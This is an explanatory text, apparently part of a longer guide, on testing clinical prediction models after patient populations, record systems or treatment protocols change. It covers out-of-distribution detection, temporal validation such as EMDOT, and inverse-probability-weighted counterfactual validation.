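Doctors need to know whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, but an unusual patient can still get a good prediction. The Ulmer study measured both how well unusual patients were detected and how well their outcomes were predicted. The table shows how well the classifiers predicted death in groups absent from their training data. It omits one classifier that performed poorly throughout. On ordinary test patients, the AUROC was about 0.82 to 0.85.

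| OOD group | Did the detectors recognise it? | AUROC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | Yes | 0.34–0.47 |
| Emergency patients | Barely better than guessing | 0.71–0.75 |
| Elective patients | No | 0.86–0.88 |
| Patients from the other database | Best with the autoencoder and PPCA | 0.84–0.91 |

Withholding predictions would have been sensible for newborns but unnecessary for most patients from the other database, at least judging by how well the models ranked them. The emergency group is the dangerous case because predictions got worse without a clear warning. Emergency patients made up 87% of the data, so part of that decline may come from training the models on only the remaining 13%.

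A newer Dutch study did find larger prediction errors for patients who were unlike the training patients. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, studied 10,693 patients who received a new heart valve through a catheter at five hospitals. They trained a model of 30-day mortality on patients from four hospitals, tested it on patients from the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. They used an autoencoder to measure how much each test patient differed from the training patients. At all five hospitals, errors were markedly larger for the patients who differed most.

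They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1). This score depends on how common the outcome is. A model that correctly gives every patient a 3% risk scores 0.029, while one that correctly gives every patient a 10% risk scores 0.09. If the dissimilar patients died more often, their scores would have been worse even with perfectly calibrated predictions. The result supports extra caution with dissimilar patients, but it doesn't show how much less accurate the model was for them.

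The study also reweighted each test hospital's patients to resemble the training patients. At three hospitals, this removed or reduced the gap between internal and external performance, so differences in patient mix probably explained much of it. At a fourth, a larger gap remained, which could mean that patients with the same characteristics had different outcomes there.

A detector can't identify a change in how treatment affects outcomes if the model's inputs stay the same. For example, rituximab made the lymphoma index too pessimistic, but a detector could not have identified this from the index's five factors.

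### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a hospital uses a discharge model for 1,000 patients a year, and 40 of them are eligible only because of a new protocol. The hospital adds a detector that performs as well as the VAE did on the first-care-unit split. At a threshold that caught 95% of OOD patients, the VAE also flagged 71.9% of in-distribution patients.

The detector would flag 38 of the 40 newly eligible patients and 690 of the other 960. Only 38 of the 728 alarms would be correct, so doctors would have to review about 19 alarms for each newly eligible patient they found. A flagged patient would have a 5.2% chance of being newly eligible, barely higher than the 4% chance for patients overall.

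A stricter threshold would reduce the workload but miss more patients. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, then at a false positive rate of 5% the detector would raise 48 false alarms but find only about 13 of the 40 patients.

When a protocol change is planned, a hospital can often avoid this trade-off by using the written rules to find newly eligible patients. A detector is more useful for unannounced changes, but then the hospital doesn't know how many unfamiliar patients to expect, so it can't calculate in advance what share of alarms will be correct.

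## Building test groups by calendar time

To check whether a model's predictions are still right after a protocol change, researchers need to sort patients and their outcomes by date. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, found that none of the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health care took time into account when testing a model.

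### How a random split hides a protocol change

Researchers usually pool patients from all years and assign them to training and test data at random. In the invented drug example, wider use of the drug lowered the observed risk from 18% to 12%. If half of the pooled patients come from each period, a model trained on a random sample will predict a risk of 15%, and about 15% of the test patients will have the outcome, so the model will look well calibrated. But the hospital will treat all its future patients under the new policy, where the risk is 12%, so the model will overstate their risk by a quarter.

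A random split also lets the model learn from patients treated after the change. A hospital that built its model before the change would have had no such patients, so its model would have predicted 18%. Only a test on later patients would have exposed that error.

Temporal validation, as in the Amsterdam discharge model, trains a model on patients from before a cut-off date and tests it on later patients. With a single cut-off, the result depends on when protocols changed relative to that date. A change two years before the cut-off affects part of the training data and all of the test data, while a change two years after it affects only some of the test patients.

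### Moving the deployment date forward

Zhou, Chen and Lipton repeat the test at many cut-off dates. Their procedure, EMDOT (Evaluation on Medical Datasets Over Time), resembles backtesting in finance, where analysts check how a strategy would have performed in the past.

1. Divide the records into periods, such as years or months.
2. Choose a simulated deployment date and set aside everything after it.
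3. Split the remaining patients into training, validation and test data, and train a model.
4. Test the model on held-out patients from the most recent period, to see how well it works when new.
5. Test the same model on all patients from each later period.
6. Move the deployment date forward by one period and start again.

With yearly data up to 2019, researchers can test a model deployed in 2013 on seven groups of patients, one for each year from 2013 to 2019, and a model deployed in 2014 on six. They can then follow one model as it ages, or compare models of different ages on the same year's patients. If every model trained before 2016 performs poorly on 2016 patients, but a model trained on 2016 data does not, something probably changed that year.

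Zhou, Chen and Lipton applied EMDOT to six data sources, including a national cancer registry, COVID-19 cases, liver transplant candidates and the Boston ICU records in MIMIC-IV. The AUROC from a random split was usually higher than the AUROC of any model a hospital could have deployed at the time. Random splits could also lead to choosing the wrong type of model. In lung cancer, a neural network slightly outperformed logistic regression on a random split (0.898 against 0.894), but logistic regression did better once the models were more than about four years old.

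The cancer models had some of the sharpest drops in performance around 2003, when the registry removed fields describing how far a tumour had spread. Performance was fairly stable in the ICU, transplant and chest X-ray data.

EMDOT's published results cover ranking but not calibration, which is often the first to worsen when treatment improves. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, an unmodified model had an AUROC of 0.88 on 152 later patients, but its calibration slope was 0.58. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. Overfitting to the original patients can produce the same slope, so the passage of time may not be the cause, but the problem would not have been visible from the AUROC alone. A rolling test should therefore also report the ratio of observed to expected outcomes for each period.

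### Drops caused by the record system

A model's performance may drop suddenly between test periods for reasons unrelated to changes in medical care. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 ICU stays to predict death in the unit. The stays came from MIMIC-III, the older version of the Boston database. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and the new system gave every bedside measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from code 211 to 220045.

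A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost up to 0.29 in AUROC when each code was a separate input. The researchers then used expert knowledge to group 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart rate codes fed the same input. This reduced the largest drop to 0.06. For predicting a stay of more than three days, grouping reduced the largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

About four fifths of the loss in mortality prediction therefore came from how the data were coded. Models that used raw codes did not recover quickly when retrained each year on all earlier records, probably because most of those records still used the old codes. One network designed to handle missing values began to recover after about two years of new data.

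A later change of codes had a similar effect on the data in MIMIC-IV. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) examined whether shifts in the data could give early warning of changes in a model's performance. They grouped 239,246 admissions by year, over 12 years, and measured how much the data differed from year to year. Separately, they trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested them on all the other years.

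Both analyses split the years into an earlier and a later block, with the boundary around 2014. Models generally did best when their training and test years came from the same block. The main cause of this pattern was the move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad chapters.

Such an early warning would be useful because a hospital can compare inputs before it knows any outcomes. But the evidence for it is weak. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which treats the 12 years as independent, although neighbouring years resemble each other. Two measures that each changed once, a year apart and for unrelated reasons, would also have passed this test. Because the researchers looked back at both kinds of change over the same years, the study doesn't show that the warning would have come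 before the loss of accuracy.

### Four predictions in one hospital

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, also used MIMIC-IV, whose records begin after the 2008 software change. They trained neural networks on ICU patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on three later groups, the last from 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, the models predicted death within 7 days, a further stay of more than 3 days, the start of invasive ventilation within 24 hours, and sepsis within 7 days.

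Predictions of death and ventilation worsened less than the other two. AUROC fell most for sepsis in 2017–2019, by 0.090. Guo and colleagues calculated what this drop would mean for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if an alarm went off at 10% risk.

| Training years | Test years | Sepsis cases missed, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
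| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with domain adaptation | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The old model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than doctors would have expected from its original test. Training on all data up to 2016 reduced both kinds of error.

More elaborate methods added little. Domain generalization looks for patterns that hold in every training period, and domain adaptation also uses data from patients in the new period whose outcomes are still unknown. Compared with ordinary training on the same years, these methods changed AUROC by at most 0.05 in either direction. Many of them try to make the network represent inputs from different periods similarly. Guo and colleagues note that earlier work had shown this can fail when the outcome rate or the link between inputs and outcome changes.

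They did not investigate why sepsis was the weak spot, but their cohort sizes suggest a possible reason. Excluding patients who already had sepsis at the time of prediction, a dynamic criterion, removed 40% of ICU patients in 2008–2010 but only 29% in 2017–2019. The equivalent exclusion for ventilation hardly changed (26% and 27%). The later sepsis cohort was therefore selected differently, perhaps because fewer patients arrived with sepsis, or because staff diagnosed or recorded it later. Either change could have altered what the model's inputs meant.

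Outside intensive care, Schuessler and colleagues (2025) found moderate drift in a study of over 24,000 patients starting cancer drugs.

### Old and new models on the same patients

A model's AUROC may fall in a later year even if the model isn't out of date, because the later patients may be harder for any model to rank. To account for this, Ji, Alaa and Sontag's *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) trains one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tests both on current patients. It counts a shift only if the newer model does significantly better and the gap in AUROC exceeds 0.01.

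Their data covered more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They tested 242 outcomes, including new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures, in 1,010 combinations of outcome and year between 2015 and 2020. They found a shift in 98 of these combinations (9.7%), including 62 in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted routine care. Of the other 36 shifts, 32 were in laboratory results, and some of those came from changes in recording, such as a new formula for kidney function.

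The simpler method of comparing the old model's AUROC in consecutive years produced quite different results. It flagged 72 combinations, 35 of which were not among the 98, and missed 61 that were. In 2020, for instance, the model for predicting who would have a colonoscopy had a higher AUROC than the year before, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better.

Ji and colleagues also searched for subgroups and found at least one affected by a shift in 93.0% of the combinations. This is less alarming than it sounds, because subgroups could be defined partly by the outcome. In their example, cancer screening starts at age 45 instead of 50, and last year's model would miss cancers that screening now finds in people aged 45 to 50. The affected subgroup would be people of that age who are diagnosed with cancer, and a doctor can't tell in advance who they are.

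In one of Ji and colleagues' cases, the share of people with congestive heart failure who had an inpatient consultation in the next three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019, while the overall share fell only from 0.52% to 0.35%. They attribute this to a change in Medicare, the public insurance programme used mainly by older Americans, which had stopped covering these consultations. A diagnosis of heart failure no longer predicted the outcome as it had before, even though the patients' illness had not changed.

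### Two periods and two rules

When a hospital knows the date of a protocol change, it can build the test around that date. In the midodrine example, the new rule cut the wait after a vasopressor infusion from 24 hours to 4 for patients whose dose had not exceeded 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Suppose it took effect on 1 March 2025. The researcher could divide the records as follows:

- Training data: patients who left the ICU before June 2024.
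- Before period: June 2024 to February 2025, without the discharges of the last week, because their 7-day outcome window would run into March.
- Transition gap: March to May 2025, while staff get used to the new rule. The test leaves these months out.
- After period: June 2025 to February 2026. These are the same months of the year as in the before period, so winter infections affect both.

In both periods, the researcher applies both rules to every ICU patient at 8 a.m. each day, using only the data available by then. For each rule, the researcher keeps the first morning the patient qualifies. This produces four groups, one for each rule in each period.

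| | Eligible under the old rule | Eligible under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before period | The patients the model was built for | The same patients, some of them a day earlier in their recovery |
| After period | Patients still in the ICU when they meet the old rule | The patients the model now receives |

The groups overlap, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
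|---|---|
| Old rule against new rule, before period | The effect of the rule on the model's inputs, with the period held constant |
| Before against after, old rule | Changes in patients, measurement and care, with the rule held constant |
| Before against after, new rule | How closely patients picked from old records resemble those who qualify in practice |
| Old rule against new rule, after period | How the rule changes the inputs under current care |
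| Old rule before against new rule after | The total change that the model has to cope with |

Researchers can compare inputs and novelty scores in all four groups, but not outcomes, because before the rule changed, patients who met only the new rule stayed in the ICU. The main test of calibration is therefore the total change between patients discharged under the old rule and patients discharged under the new one.

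A relaxed rule also distorts the old-rule group in the after period. A patient who goes to the ward 10 hours after the infusion stops never reaches 24 hours in the ICU. The patients who do reach 24 hours are mostly people who needed a higher dose or whom doctors held back for another reason, so the group looks sicker than it did before. This wouldn't happen with a rule based on something that doesn't change while the patient waits, such as age.

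Patients whose infusion ended at a dose above 0.08 can serve as a comparison group because they qualify after 24 hours under either rule, so any change in their outcomes reflects other developments in care. Suppose their ratio of observed to expected outcomes falls from 1.00 to 0.90, while the ratio for patients affected by the new rule rises from 1.00 to 1.26. If both ratios would otherwise have changed by the same proportion, the rule raised the affected patients' ratio by 40% (1.26 ÷ 0.90), not the 26% suggested by a simple before-and-after comparison. Data from several earlier periods can show whether the two ratios changed by the same proportion before the new rule.

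Small numbers of outcomes limit what one hospital can learn from test groups built by calendar time. With 50 observed outcomes, the 95% interval around the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes runs from about 24% below the estimate to 32% above it. The hospital will usually be able to detect a change in the model's inputs long before it can detect a change in calibration.

### Dates, follow-up and adoption

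Public databases often lack the dates that this design needs. To protect patients' privacy, MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues warned in *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018) that a model may then be trained on records of newer care than those it is tested on. They obtained the true years under a restricted data agreement.

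MIMIC-IV places each patient in a three-year range. Zhou, Chen and Lipton used the middle year of each range, which may have smoothed out sudden changes. Fernández-Narro and colleagues assigned each admission to a single year, which could be off by a year either way, so their boundary fell in 2014 although the new diagnosis codes arrived in 2015. Their main conclusions were the same when they used the three-year groups. However, if a protocol started in March 2015, the 2014–2016 group would mix patients from before and after the change, and researchers would need the hospital's own dates to study it.

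Hospitals may have exact dates for their patients but no record of when their protocols changed. *Development and Temporal Validation of Staged Prediction Models*, which covers more than two decades of operations for thymic tumours, could not measure the effect of individual changes in practice because information on surgical, anaesthetic and imaging protocols was incomplete.

At each simulated deployment date, a model should learn only from outcomes that doctors would already have known. Outcomes that take a long time to observe therefore require a long gap between the last training patient and deployment. If the outcome is five-year survival, a model deployed at the start of 2010 can use patients diagnosed up to the end of 2004. The cancer models in EMDOT, as published, learn from patients diagnosed right up to the deployment date. No hospital could have built these models on that date,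 because the most recent patients' five-year outcomes were not yet known. For the ICU discharge model, a gap of one week is enough.

Doctors may also take months to adopt a new rule. A monthly chart of how many patients leave within 24 hours of stopping the infusion would show when the transition gap can end. Partial adoption dilutes the rule's effect. If early discharge raises the risk from 5% to 9%, but only 40% of eligible patients leave early, the average risk among eligible patients is 6.6%.

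Grouping all patients by date, as in the British Columbia study of rituximab, avoids the selection bias of comparing only those who left early. Doctors choose which patients leave early, and probably choose the ones they worry about least. The result of grouping by date describes the protocol as doctors used it, and that use also determines how well the model works.

### Changes that coincide with the protocol

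Hospitals sometimes change their software and their care in the same year. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found a way to separate the effects of the two. Their model predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. Its AUROC was 0.778 on 2019–2020 patients, using data from a research database, and 0.767 on 2020–2021 patients, using a live feed from the hospital's records.

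They then extracted the data for the 2020–2021 patients again, this time from the research database, and the AUROC was 0.783. With the data source held constant, the AUROC rose by 0.005 over the year, while using the live feed instead lowered it by 0.016. The 95% interval for the overall drop ran from −0.033 to 0.056, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

The Brier score, where lower is better, followed a different pattern. It worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 between the two years, and the live feed added only 0.003. Both values are very poor for an infection that affected less than 1% of hospital stays, since predicting 0.6% for everyone would have scored about 0.006. The model's outputs were far too high to serve as probabilities in either year, and the worsening mostly means that they rose further among patients who never caught the infection.

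A hospital that changes a discharge rule and its record system together could use the same method, as long as the old data source still works. If it doesn't, grouping codes into clinical concepts can remove part of the difference, as it did in Boston. Neither approach can separate two clinical changes that begin on the same day, such as a new discharge rule and more nurses on the wards. To separate those, the researcher needs patients affected by only one of the changes, or another hospital that introduced them at different times.

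### More data or newer data

After a protocol change, a hospital has many patients from the old period and few from the new one. Zhou, Chen and Lipton compared training on all earlier periods with training on only the latest four. To separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its age, they also trained models on a random sample of the full history that was no larger than the recent window.

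As models aged, those trained on the full history were generally more reliable than those trained only on a recent window. In the ICU, transplant, X-ray and regional COVID-19 data, this was probably because they were trained on more patients, since the advantage disappeared when the samples were the same size. In the cancer registry, models trained only on recent years relied on fields that the registry later removed. The exception was the national COVID-19 data, which had 941,140 patients and relatively few inputs. There, models trained on the recent window were better at every model age.

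Old data can remain useful for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all of them on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2013 data ranked patients by risk of death as well as the one trained on 2017 data (AUROC 0.881 and 0.878), while the model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852.

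These comparisons measured ranking during general changes over time. We need a different calculation when a protocol changes the risk of otherwise identical patients. Suppose the hospital in the drug example has 900 patients from before the change, with an 18% risk, and 100 from after it, with a 12% risk. Pooling them gives a prediction of 17.4%, which is 5.4 percentage points too high for the next patient. An estimate from the 100 new patients alone has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it will usually be closer to the truth. With only 20 new patients, the standard error would be 7.3 points, and the pooled prediction would often be closer despite its bias.

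## Testing predictions when treatment affects the outcome

When a new protocol gives more patients an effective drug, fewer have the outcome, so the model will overpredict when tested on later patients. Whether the model is wrong depends on which risk its developers wanted to predict. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know the patient's risk without it, and wider prescribing doesn't change that risk.

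### Three questions about a patient's risk

In the earlier drug example, the outcome occurred in 20% of patients without the drug and 10% with it. Now suppose half of these patients have severe disease and half have mild disease. The drug lowers the risk from 30% to 15% in severe patients and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Staff record severity, but the model doesn't use it, so every patient gets the same prediction. The old protocol gave the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. A new protocol gives it to 80% of both.

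| Question | Answer under the old protocol | Answer under the new protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What is the risk under current practice? | 13.5% | 12% |
| What is the risk without the drug? | 20% | 20% |
| What is the risk if every patient gets the drug? | 10% | 10% |

The risk under current practice is an average over the treatment policy, so it changes with the protocol. *From algorithms to action* points out that ordinary outcome models assume doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions. The risk without the drug and the risk under a stated plan, such as treating everyone, don't depend on how many patients get the drug. They stay correct after the protocol changes if the drug works as before, the mix of severe and mild patients stays the same, and the rest of care doesn't change. "Without the drug" still includes patients' other usual treatments, so better nursing could make the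 20% figure outdated.

A patient's estimated risk can differ widely depending on how the prediction accounts for later treatment. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) studied 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they estimated a 43% risk of dying within ten years under the transplant practice of the time, and 59% to 62% if nobody received a transplant. They also estimated a 34% chance of dying before getting a transplant. Both the 43% and the 34% would change if kidneys became easier to get.

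Doctors who mistake one of these risks for another may treat the wrong patients. The developers of QRISK3, the British cardiovascular score, included only people who weren't taking statins at the start, but didn't account for statins that people began later. Its predictions are therefore lower than the risks people would face without statins. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that a doctor who reads them as risks without statins may fail to treat patients who would benefit.

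Many publications don't make clear which risk their models predict. A review that van Geloven and colleagues cite found 16 models of time to death on dialysis. For five, follow-up ended at transplantation, with no explanation of what this meant for the prediction. Three counted deaths after transplantation, three excluded patients who received a transplant, and the reports on the other five didn't describe how transplants were handled. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* found that cardiovascular studies also often report treatment in too little detail for readers to judge its effect on accuracy.

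Some prediction models don't need to answer "what if" questions. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) reject the claim that prediction models without causal reasoning are futile or harmful, because these models aim to estimate the probability of an outcome. A hospital planning next month's beds, for example, needs to know the risk under current practice, though it has to check the prediction again whenever practice changes.

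### Why testing on untreated patients misleads

Suppose a model correctly predicts that the patients in the example have a 20% risk without the drug. A researcher tests it on 1,000 patients treated under the old protocol. Half of them received the drug, so only 13.5% have the outcome. The obvious remedy is to test the model only on the 500 who didn't receive it.

| | All patients | Untreated patients | Outcomes among the untreated | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted outcomes |
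|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 100 | 30 | 5 | 500 | 150 |
| Mild | 500 | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 70 (14%) | | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

Only 14% of the untreated patients have the outcome, so the correct model appears too pessimistic. The protocol sent most severe patients to the treated group, leaving four mild patients for every severe one among the untreated. If the researcher lowered the prediction to 14%, doctors would underestimate patients' risk without the drug.

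The last three columns show how inverse probability weighting solves the problem. Each untreated patient gets a weight equal to 1 divided by the probability that a patient of the same severity goes untreated. That probability is 0.2 for severe patients and 0.8 for mild patients, so their weights are 5 and 1.25. The weighted group has the original mix of severities, and its outcome rate is 20%.

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, apply the same weights to a model's squared error. For a treatment option *a*, which can be "no drug", the estimated error is

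(1/*n*) × Σᵢ [*I*(*A*ᵢ = *a*) / π(*a*|*x*ᵢ)] × (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)².

Here *n* is the number of patients in the test, *p*ᵢ is the prediction for patient *i*, and *y*ᵢ is the outcome. *I*(*A*ᵢ = *a*) is 1 if the patient received option *a* and 0 otherwise, so it removes everyone else. The weight comes from the treatment policy π(*a*|*x*ᵢ). The policy can use recorded traits that the prediction model leaves out, such as severity in this example.

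In the untreated patients, without weights, the correct prediction of 20% has an average squared error of 0.124 and a wrong prediction of 14% has an error of 0.120, so the wrong prediction looks better. With weights, the errors are 0.160 for the correct prediction and 0.164 for the wrong one.

Boyer and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation with a numerical outcome. They compared an ordinary regression with one designed to predict outcomes without treatment. The ordinary regression had the smaller error when tested on the simulated patients' outcomes under existing treatment (2.9 against 5.5), but the larger error in an untreated population (3.6 against 1.0). The weighted formula recovered both untreated-population errors.

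Researchers can also use weighting to test predictions under a stated treatment plan. If the plan is to treat everyone, they keep the 400 severe and 100 mild patients who received the drug. The raw outcome rate in this group is 13%. Weighting each severe patient by 1.25 and each mild patient by 5 corrects the rate to 10%. If the plan treats only some patients, researchers keep everyone whose treatment matched the plan.

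### When a protocol treats everyone

Suppose the old protocol had given the drug to every severe patient. The untreated group would contain only mild patients, and their weighted outcome rate would be 10%, half the true figure. Weighting could not correct this, because there would be no untreated severe patients to weight. Weighting therefore requires that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving the option being tested, a condition called positivity.

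Strict protocols often leave no similar patients who were treated differently. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that always starts dialysis when creatinine exceeds 3.0, which leaves no undialysed patients above that level. In the midodrine example, the old rule kept every patient in the ICU for 24 hours after the infusion, so there are no patients who left sooner.

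Weighted estimates are also unstable when a protocol allows few exceptions. If the hospital treated 98% of severe patients, 10 of the 500 would go untreated and each would get a weight of 50. One more outcome among those 10 would raise the estimated risk for the whole group by 5 percentage points.

Confidence intervals can also be unreliable when there are few patients. *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* (Hruza, Sjölander and colleagues, 2025) used weighting to compare a treatment rule with standard care in simulated data. With 2,000 patients, about 94% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference. With 200 patients, that share fell to about 30% when the rule and standard care were equally good. A hospital that tests a model soon after a protocol change may have no more than 200 patients.

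One way around the problem is to consider a smaller change in treatment. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* multiplies every patient's odds of treatment by a factor δ, which turns a treatment probability π into δπ / (δπ + 1 − π). In the example, halving the odds lowers the share treated from 80% to 67% among severe patients and from 20% to 11% among mild ones, and raises the average risk from 13.5% to 14.7%. Patients whom doctors always treat keep a probability of 1, so the calculation doesn't require an estimate of how they would fare untreated. The method suits a planned cut in supply, but it can't show what would happen if a hospital stopped treating a group it had always treated.

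### How the options compare

*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) simulated tests of models that predict patients' risk if untreated. Half of the 1,000 patients in each test received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome. The models were well calibrated for untreated patients, so a sound test should give an observed-to-expected outcome ratio of 1.00.

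| Who received treatment | Ignore treatment | Exclude treated patients | Weight, then exclude treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| More often patients at higher risk | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Nearly everyone above an 18% risk | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| More often patients at higher risk, partly because of a strong unrecorded trait | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Ignoring treatment made the models look too pessimistic in every row. Excluding treated patients worked surprisingly well in the second and third rows because treatment depended only on traits that the model used, so treated and untreated patients with the same prediction were alike. In the severity example, doctors used a trait that the model didn't, so patients with the same prediction differed depending on whether they were treated.

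In the third row, the ratio from weighting varied so much between repetitions (standard deviation 0.44) that a single test would be almost useless, which the averages don't show. Weighting also gave an average AUROC of 0.57, compared with a true value of 0.67. Excluding treated patients gave 0.60 because it removed most of the high-risk patients whom the model should rank highest.

The researcher has to exclude the treated patients and weight the rest. When Pajouheshnia and colleagues weighted all patients in the second scenario, including the treated ones, the ratio was 0.79. This was hardly better than ignoring treatment, because the treated patients' outcomes still reflected the drug's effect.

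This detail helps explain an apparent conflict with Groenwold, Moons and colleagues (2016), *Explicit inclusion of treatment in prognostic modelling was recommended*, which found little benefit from weighting when building a model. Their weighted model kept the treated patients and had no term for treatment. They preferred to add treatment as a predictor and set it to "untreated" when making predictions. In a simulated trial with a 10% risk threshold for treatment, a model that ignored treatment had a false-negative rate (patients left untreated who should have been treated) of 0.208, compared with 0.058 for one that included it. False-positive decisions were more frequent with treatment included, at 0.035 compared with 0.002.

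In their simulation, treatment started at the beginning of follow-up and stayed constant, so a doctor would know the patient's treatment when making the prediction, and the model could use it. If treatment starts after the index time, the doctor doesn't yet know whether the patient will receive it. Entering the later treatment as a baseline predictor will rarely give the right risk, according to *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification* (2023), because the reasons for starting treatment also affect the outcome.

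The estimated effect of a treatment can even have the wrong sign. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that prediction models often associate blood pressure drugs with higher cardiovascular risk, although the drugs lower it. People who take them tend to have had worse blood pressure for longer.

Adding treatment to an existing model is also a poor way to test it. Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise against this, and against recalibrating the model first, because either step changes the model under test. Recalibration would remove the effect of the drug along with any other error in the average prediction, so a faulty model could pass the test.

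### Treatments that start during follow-up

Suppose a model predicts the ten-year risk of heart disease without statins. A woman in the test data starts a statin in year four because her cholesterol has risen. Excluding her would discard four years of follow-up and select patients based on something that happened after the prediction.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, count a patient's follow-up only until she departs from the treatment plan, which here is "never take statins". They then give more weight to similar patients who are still following the plan. If 90% of such patients stay off statins each year, one who is still off them after three years counts as 1/0.9³, or 1.37 patients. The researcher has to estimate the probabilities of staying off statins from the test data, because doctors there may prescribe differently from those who treated the training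 patients.

Counterfactual validation estimates how well the predictions would match the outcomes if everyone had followed a given treatment plan. In simulations, it correctly identified both good and poor models, whereas testing only on patients who had followed the plan made a correct model look miscalibrated for people who never took the treatment.

Keogh and van Geloven then applied their method to 43,190 people who joined the American liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019. They built one model for each option and tested both on a random 30% of the data. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years.

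| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| C-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |

Average calibration was good for both options, but the model of risk after a transplant was barely able to rank patients by risk. A single test under current practice would have combined the two results. Separate tests of each option are still uncommon. Keogh and van Geloven report that none of the 13 studies in a review of methods for predicting risk under a given treatment had assessed how well its predictions performed.

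Similar weights can help build a model. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2018) uses them for treatments that patients start after the prediction. A marginal structural model relates the outcome to the patient's initial characteristics and later treatment, using weights to offset the reasons for treatment. Setting treatment to "none" then gives the untreated risk. Later cholesterol readings are used only to calculate the weights, so a doctor can make a prediction without them.

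### Unmeasured confounding

If staff had not recorded severity, the researcher in the first example would have estimated the untreated risk at 14% instead of 20%, with no sign of the error. This is unmeasured confounding, the problem of missing traits described earlier, and weighting can't correct for it. Van Geloven and colleagues say that only the people who made the treatment decisions can judge whether the recorded traits explain those decisions.

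The bias can be in either direction. If transplant doctors chose fitter patients for reasons missing from the Dutch dialysis records, the patients who went without a transplant were unusually frail, and the estimate of 59% to 62% is too high. Van Geloven and colleagues obtained that range from four methods, but the methods' agreement is weak reassurance because all four could lack the same information.

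Avoiding unmeasured confounding can conflict with positivity, the requirement that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. A protocol that leaves no room for judgement makes treatment depend only on recorded measurements, which removes unmeasured confounding but leaves no comparable untreated patients. If doctors use their judgement, some comparable patients go untreated, but perhaps for reasons nobody recorded.

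Weighting can improve on a simpler test even when its assumptions fail. Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated those assumptions in one set of simulations, and in 58 of 64 comparisons their method was still less biased than testing only patients who followed the plan. But weighting can also do worse than ignoring treatment. In the last row of Pajouheshnia and colleagues' results, which involves a strong unrecorded trait, weighting gave a ratio of 0.38 and ignoring treatment gave 0.76. This case is extreme, because the trait had four times the effect of either predictor in the model. When the trait was only as strong as each predictor, weighting did better, with a ratio of 0.87 compared with 0.75 for ignoring treatment.

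Doubly robust estimation extends weighting with a second model that predicts the error for each kind of patient. The result is right if either the treatment model or the error model is right. This protects against a wrong formula in one model, but not against a trait missing from both.

Boyer and colleagues used data from an American study and three estimators to assess how well a cardiovascular model would predict outcomes if nobody took statins. The estimated squared error was 0.086 with the error model alone, 0.109 with weighting and 0.090 with the doubly robust method. The three estimates should agree on average if both supporting models are correct, so the spread suggests that at least one of those models was wrong. Agreement would have been encouraging but could not have ruled out a missing trait.

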